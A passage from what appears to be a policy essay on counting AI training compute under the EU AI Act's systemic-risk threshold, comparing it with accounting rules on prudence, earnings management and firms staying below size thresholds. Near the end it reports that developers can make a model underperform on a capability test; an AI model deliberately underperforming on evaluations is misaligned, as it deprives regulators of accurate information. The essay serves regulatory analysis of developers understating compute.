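Taking the higher figure would make little sense here, because one figure describes the grid that the company draws on and the other describes what it has paid for. Their average, 2,200 tonnes, would describe neither. The same problem arises with compute when one estimate includes recomputation and the other doesn't, so the regulator has to decide what to count before it compares methods.

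Publishing both figures helps a careful reader, but someone still has to decide which one counts towards a target or a threshold. A company may set its climate target using either figure, as long as it says which, and many would prefer the one that certificates can reduce.

### Prudence against neutrality

Accountants have long objected to rules that always err in one direction. When no standard covers a transaction, paragraph 10 of IAS 8 requires a company to develop a policy that produces information that is "neutral, ie free from bias" and also "prudent". These requirements conflict if prudence means always reporting the worse figure.

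Suppose a company expects a lawsuit to cost between $40 million and $60 million, with $50 million the most likely amount. If it records $60 million to be safe and the case costs $50 million, the extra $10 million increases its profit when the case ends. A company that did this in every good year could build a reserve to hide its bad years. The board's Conceptual Framework, revised in 2018, therefore treats prudence as caution under uncertainty and does not allow a company to deliberately overstate its liabilities. By that standard, always reporting the highest of several estimates is biased rather than prudent.

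Bank regulators can accept the bias because their figure has one main purpose, making sure banks hold enough capital. Published accounts have many readers, and a figure that is cautious for a lender may mislead someone selling shares. Training compute is somewhere in between, because it determines whether a model crosses the threshold, but people also use it to compare models, estimate energy consumption and apply the one-third limit to modified models.

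Requiring developers to report the highest figure is meant to stop them from avoiding obligations, but it would be more lenient on customers who modify their models. The customer that used 0.30 to adapt model A would escape a provider's obligations because the developer would have to report 0.95 instead of 0.80.

The highest figures are also unreliable for comparisons over time. A's and C's come from the hardware method and B's from the architecture method, so the apparent steady growth, from 0.95 for A to 1.10 for B and 1.15 for C, is as misleading as the trend under free choice.

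The regulator could avoid both problems by asking the developer for the two totals and a best estimate. The higher total would determine only whether officials review the model. The best estimate would apply to everything else, including the one-third limit. The developer would have to explain the best estimate whenever the two totals fell on opposite sides of a legal limit.

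## What the three rules leave open

A developer could declare its method, disclose its inputs and calculate both totals, and still understate its compute. It could leave out activities that a stricter reader would count, report a figure from the low end of the 30% margin, or falsify its records. It could also redesign its training to stay below the threshold, which may be legal. The three rules help with some of these problems much more than others.

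### One method, four boundaries

Proposals for counting training compute disagree most about synthetic data, discarded runs and the teacher (or "parent") models used in distillation.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including rejected samples, but not the compute used to train teacher models. It also excludes failed experiments and publicly accessible synthetic data, which developers may be unable to tell apart from other public data.

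Erben and colleagues count an activity if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They count the compute for running a teacher model that provides "soft labels" (probabilities for each possible answer), but exclude the compute for generating reusable synthetic data, since other models could learn from it too. They acknowledge that this exclusion conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

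The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded runs and does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Casper and colleagues would count nearly all the compute the developer uses to produce the final system, including discarded runs and the training of teacher models. They exempt free, open resources and work that only reduces risks to society. They call leaving out a teacher's training the "distillation loophole" and praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting teacher models. The final guidelines leave the teacher's training out.

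Suppose a developer uses the architecture method for everything and has the following totals, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Activity | Compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | – | 0.15 |
| Running the teacher for soft labels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
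| Training the teacher | 2.00 | – | – | – | 2.00 |
| Discarded runs | 0.20 | – | – | – | 0.20 |
| Total | | **1.05** | 0.90 | 0.80 | **3.25** |

The totals in the table are based on the assumptions that the Forum excludes whatever it does not mention and that the Commission's general rule covers soft labels. The highest total is four times the lowest, although the developer used the same method throughout. By comparison, estimates from the hardware and architecture methods differ by an average factor of 1.4.

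The gap can be even larger when a model generates its own training data. For the Go program AlphaGo Zero, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Other boundary questions hardly change the total. Training the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model.

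### Declaring the boundary as a policy

A developer's boundary, meaning which activities it counts, corresponds to an accounting policy, so the developer should declare it along with the method. It would then have to treat the same activity the same way for every model, explain any change and restate its earlier figures. The developer couldn't adopt a narrower boundary than the Commission's, but it could record how it interprets the unclear parts of the Commission's boundary.

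The line between rejected samples, which count, and failed experiments, which don't, is unclear. Suppose a developer generates ten datasets, each taking 0.03 units of compute, and trains on only one. The datasets add 0.30 units if the other nine are rejected samples, but only 0.03 if they are failed experiments. If the rest of the model's training took 0.80 units, the total is 1.10 or 0.83. Either interpretation seems defensible, but a developer shouldn't be able to switch between them from one model to the next.

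As with declared methods, two developers' figures still might not be comparable. The Commission would have to settle the most important questions for everyone, but it could at least see from the declarations where interpretations differ.

The exemption for public data also lets a developer publish its synthetic data shortly before training and leave out the compute that produced it. Casper and colleagues sensibly suggest counting any open resource that the developer itself released recently, for example within six months before development began.

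The other two rules help less with deciding which activities count. Disclosure reveals an omission only if the developer also lists the activities it leaves out, and using the highest estimate still leaves out work that both methods omit.

### A margin that straddles the threshold

The Commission's 30% margin means that a reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP is compatible with a true 1.3 × 10^25. The margin stays the same even after training, when the developer has complete records.

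A narrower margin would leave less room for understatement but require better measurement. The table shows how much better, using the earlier model of errors on the log scale with standard deviation σ:

| Margin | Highest true amount behind a report of 1.0 | Lowest report that could hide a true 1.0 | σ needed for 95% of honest estimates to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
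| 10% | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.025 |

With σ = 0.3, the value in the earlier examples, about 31% of honest estimates would fall outside even the 30% margin. A 10% margin would be unrealistic for a developer that has to guess its utilisation, but reasonable for one that has measured it and counted its tokens.

The margin could therefore shrink as the developer learns more. Erben and colleagues propose a first notification three to four weeks before training, a more detailed one when training ends and another when the model is final. The Commission could allow a 30% margin in the first notification and 10% in the later two. A developer might also combine its two estimates. The same study recommends their geometric mean in its main text but their harmonic mean in its annex. For an average pair of estimates, the geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each, so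 a 20% margin would usually cover the disagreement between methods.

Alternatively, the developer could be required to notify whenever the upper end of the margin reached the threshold. With a 30% margin, it would have to notify for any reported figure of 0.77 or more, so the developer in the three-model example would have to notify even if it chose its most convenient figures of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Officials would use the notice only to decide which models to look at, and it need not bring the duties for systemic risk.

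Letting each developer state its own margin, up to a maximum of 30%, would be fairer. A developer that reported 0.85 with a margin of 10% would have an upper limit of 0.94 and would not need to notify. With a margin of 20%, the upper limit would be 1.02, so it would have to notify. Careful measurement would save developers paperwork, but they would also be tempted to claim more precision than they had, so the filing should include the evidence for the margin.

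A compulsory notice at 0.77 would go beyond Article 52, so it would probably need a change in the law. The Commission could still ask for a voluntary notice in its non-binding guidelines.

Regulators should also avoid adding a second allowance to the 30% margin. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave activities out of detailed tracking if those activities together used less than 20% of the total compute. If developers could also leave them out of the reported total, a model that took 1.5 units could have a tracked total of just over 1.2, and the 30% margin would then allow a report of about 0.93. The Commission's guidelines have no such exemption.

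### How companies respond when reporting rules tighten

Companies that can't change the reported figure may change the activity behind it. A manager who wants a higher profit this year can lower an estimate of bad debts, which affects only the accounts. The manager can also postpone advertising or repairs, which researchers call "real" earnings management because it changes what the business does.

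*Economic Effects of Tightening Accounting Standards to Restrict Earnings Management* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2005) models managers who can raise reported profit through accounting choices or through costly business decisions. Standard-setters can restrict only the accounting choices. Tighter standards make reported profit more reliable, so investors react to it more strongly, and managers gain more from raising it through business decisions. The total cost of manipulation can therefore rise.

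Their mechanism doesn't carry over directly to compute, because the legal duties at the threshold don't grow when estimates become more reliable. But a developer could still switch from changing its formula to shrinking its model, simply because shrinking costs less than the duties. Suppose the duties would cost it €20 million, and making the model slightly smaller would cost €5 million in lost quality. The developer can keep the larger model if another formula puts it below the threshold, but if a declared-method rule prevents that, it may prefer to shrink the model and lose the €5 million.

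The evidence on companies is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2004) compares American companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting rules. Manipulation through the accounts had increased since 1987 and fell significantly after the Act, while manipulation through business decisions had been falling and then rose significantly.

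A later study, *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods*, found instead that real earnings management fell in both the short and the long run, while manipulation through the accounts fell at first and then returned to its old level. If this is right, companies may eventually go back to manipulating their accounts. Before-and-after comparisons like these also can't easily separate the effect of regulation from everything else that changed at the time.

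### Companies that stay below a threshold

European accounting rules offer a closer parallel, because a private company's duties increase when it crosses a size threshold. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) examines how many companies hold back their growth to avoid these extra duties. Small companies in the UK and Germany, for example, could publish a short balance sheet without an income statement, while medium-sized ones had to publish both. A company usually moved up a category when two of three measures (assets, sales and employees) exceeded their thresholds for two years in a row.

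The study covered 12 countries from 2003 to 2011. Bernard and colleagues compared the number of companies just below each threshold with the number just above it, using 503,666 observations within 2% of a threshold. Governments sometimes moved the thresholds, so the researchers could check that the clusters of companies moved too.

At least 8% of the companies that would otherwise have been just above a threshold stayed below it to avoid publishing an income statement, and at least 4% did so to avoid a compulsory audit. Companies that reduced their assets to avoid publishing an income statement cut those assets by about 6.5% on average. One way to reduce assets is to sell unpaid customer bills at a discount and use the money to repay debt, which the researchers estimate would cost about 8% of a year's earnings.

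Companies could also pay overtime instead of hiring, at a premium of roughly 40% in the UK, or split in two. In Germany, splitting typically cost well over €20,000 in transitional fees alone. These are substantial costs for a small business just to keep its income statement private.

The 8% figure is weak evidence of how many AI developers would do the same, since their costs and benefits are very different. A regulator would also struggle to detect the pattern. If 30 models were near the threshold and 8% of their developers had held back, only two or three models would be affected, too few to distinguish from chance.

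### What the equivalent would be in training

The simplest response would be to train a little less. For model B, just over 9% fewer tokens would be enough, which is about three weeks' growth in training compute at the current rate. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds create incentives to redesign training, but they don't report any developer doing so.

A real cut of this kind is not evasion, and it will generally make the model less capable if nothing else changes. It would be a problem if the developer moved the compute somewhere the law doesn't count it and kept the capability.

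The developer has several ways to do this. It could put 2.00 units into a teacher and 0.80 into the smaller model that it sells, since the Commission excludes the teacher's training from the smaller model's total. If it also sold the teacher, that model would have its own total and the developer would have separate duties for it, but those duties might not apply if it kept the teacher to itself. The developer could also train a smaller model and run it longer on each answer, which moves compute from training to use after release.

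A declared boundary wouldn't prevent any of this, because the developer can move activity across the boundary without changing it. Itemised disclosure would at least show that the teacher model's share had grown. Only a wider boundary, which Casper and colleagues recommend for teacher models, would stop the developer from gaining by the move.

They also propose a separate threshold for development cost. A developer could replace machine-generated data, which takes a lot of compute to produce, with human-written data, which takes none but costs more. This would lower the project's compute but raise its cost, so the project might cross the cost threshold instead.

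Erben and colleagues are sceptical of cost thresholds. They put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, but the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so the same training would cost only about $2.8 million three years later. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and they would need separate accounting rules to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

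### False inputs and unreported runs

Consistency rules depend on developers reporting their inputs honestly. A developer that omitted the same tenth of its training from both its chip logs and its token counts could still follow its declared method perfectly.

Cloud companies' billing records would be harder to falsify. According to Erben and colleagues, these records can also indicate what the customer was doing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips for weeks, with fast connections between them, is probably training a large model. But a determined developer could split the work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the whole run.

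Another check infers compute from performance. Larger training runs predictably improve a model's test results, so officials could look for models that score unusually well for their reported compute. This check needs no confidential information and could be used for spot checks on models reported far below the threshold. But better data or a good teacher model would also raise a model's score, so an unusually high score is only a reason to ask questions.

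Staff may be the best source, because they can say whether an omission was deliberate. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

Unreported runs are harder to find because officials have no figure to check. The same study suggests that cloud companies should identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators should keep a register of large computing clusters. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second.

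That is far too high for the EU's purposes. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in less than three days. Model C's developer used 4,000. A register would have to start at about 2,400 H100s to include every cluster that could reach the threshold in a four-month run at that utilisation. Most such clusters are outside the EU, so the register would also depend on other governments. Tamper-resistant logs on the chips could give stronger evidence, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available.

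### Whether the penalties are large enough

The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can also designate the model itself. According to the Commission, the extra duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so the developer can't avoid them by staying silent.

How well this deters a developer depends on its size. Suppose concealment saves €20 million in duties and the Commission always imposes the maximum fine:

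| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection at which the expected fine equals the saving |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | Never, even at 100% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 67% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 7% |

The table leaves out damage to a company's reputation and the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost far more than a fine. But it suggests that fines alone are a weak deterrent for smaller developers unless officials can detect most false reports.

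Bernard and colleagues think that few of the companies in their study simply lied about their size. Tax authorities in much of Europe use the same accounts, and about 21% of German manufacturers face a tax audit in a given year. False reporting in Germany can lead to up to three years in prison. No comparable authority uses AI developers' compute figures.

### Whether precision is worth its cost

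Even an exact figure, honestly reported, would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on models that reason for longer before they answer. In one study they cite, specialised training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematical reasoning test from 45% to 68%, with about 2% of the compute used in its original training.

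Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Compared with that, the difference between 0.90 and 1.15 looks trivial. They also argue that the exact method of measurement is "not critical", because the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error corresponds to about ten weeks of growth. (Heim also co-wrote the JRC study.)

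This is a good argument against demanding great precision, but a weaker one against consistency rules. If a developer's training compute stays near the threshold, ten weeks of growth won't make up for a low estimate, and a developer free to choose its method could keep its estimates for one model after another below the threshold.

The imperfect link between compute and capability also matters less if officials use the threshold only to choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an "initial filter" and deciding on safeguards after testing the model. The Commission can also designate a capable model that used little compute, so it doesn't have to lower the threshold to catch every efficient model.

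The alternatives also have problems. Erben and colleagues point out that officials can't test a model's capabilities before it exists, and that developers can make a model underperform on a test. A developer that would choose a compute formula for convenience might well choose a test the same way.

The same study recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many older models. Models A, B and C would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, but other models would be near the new threshold. A report of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP with a 30% margin could be off by as much as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the current threshold.

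Because compute is a rough guide to risk, the rules should be easy to apply. Officials shouldn't spend months deciding whether a model took 0.98 or 1.02 units of compute when they could spend that time testing what the model can do.
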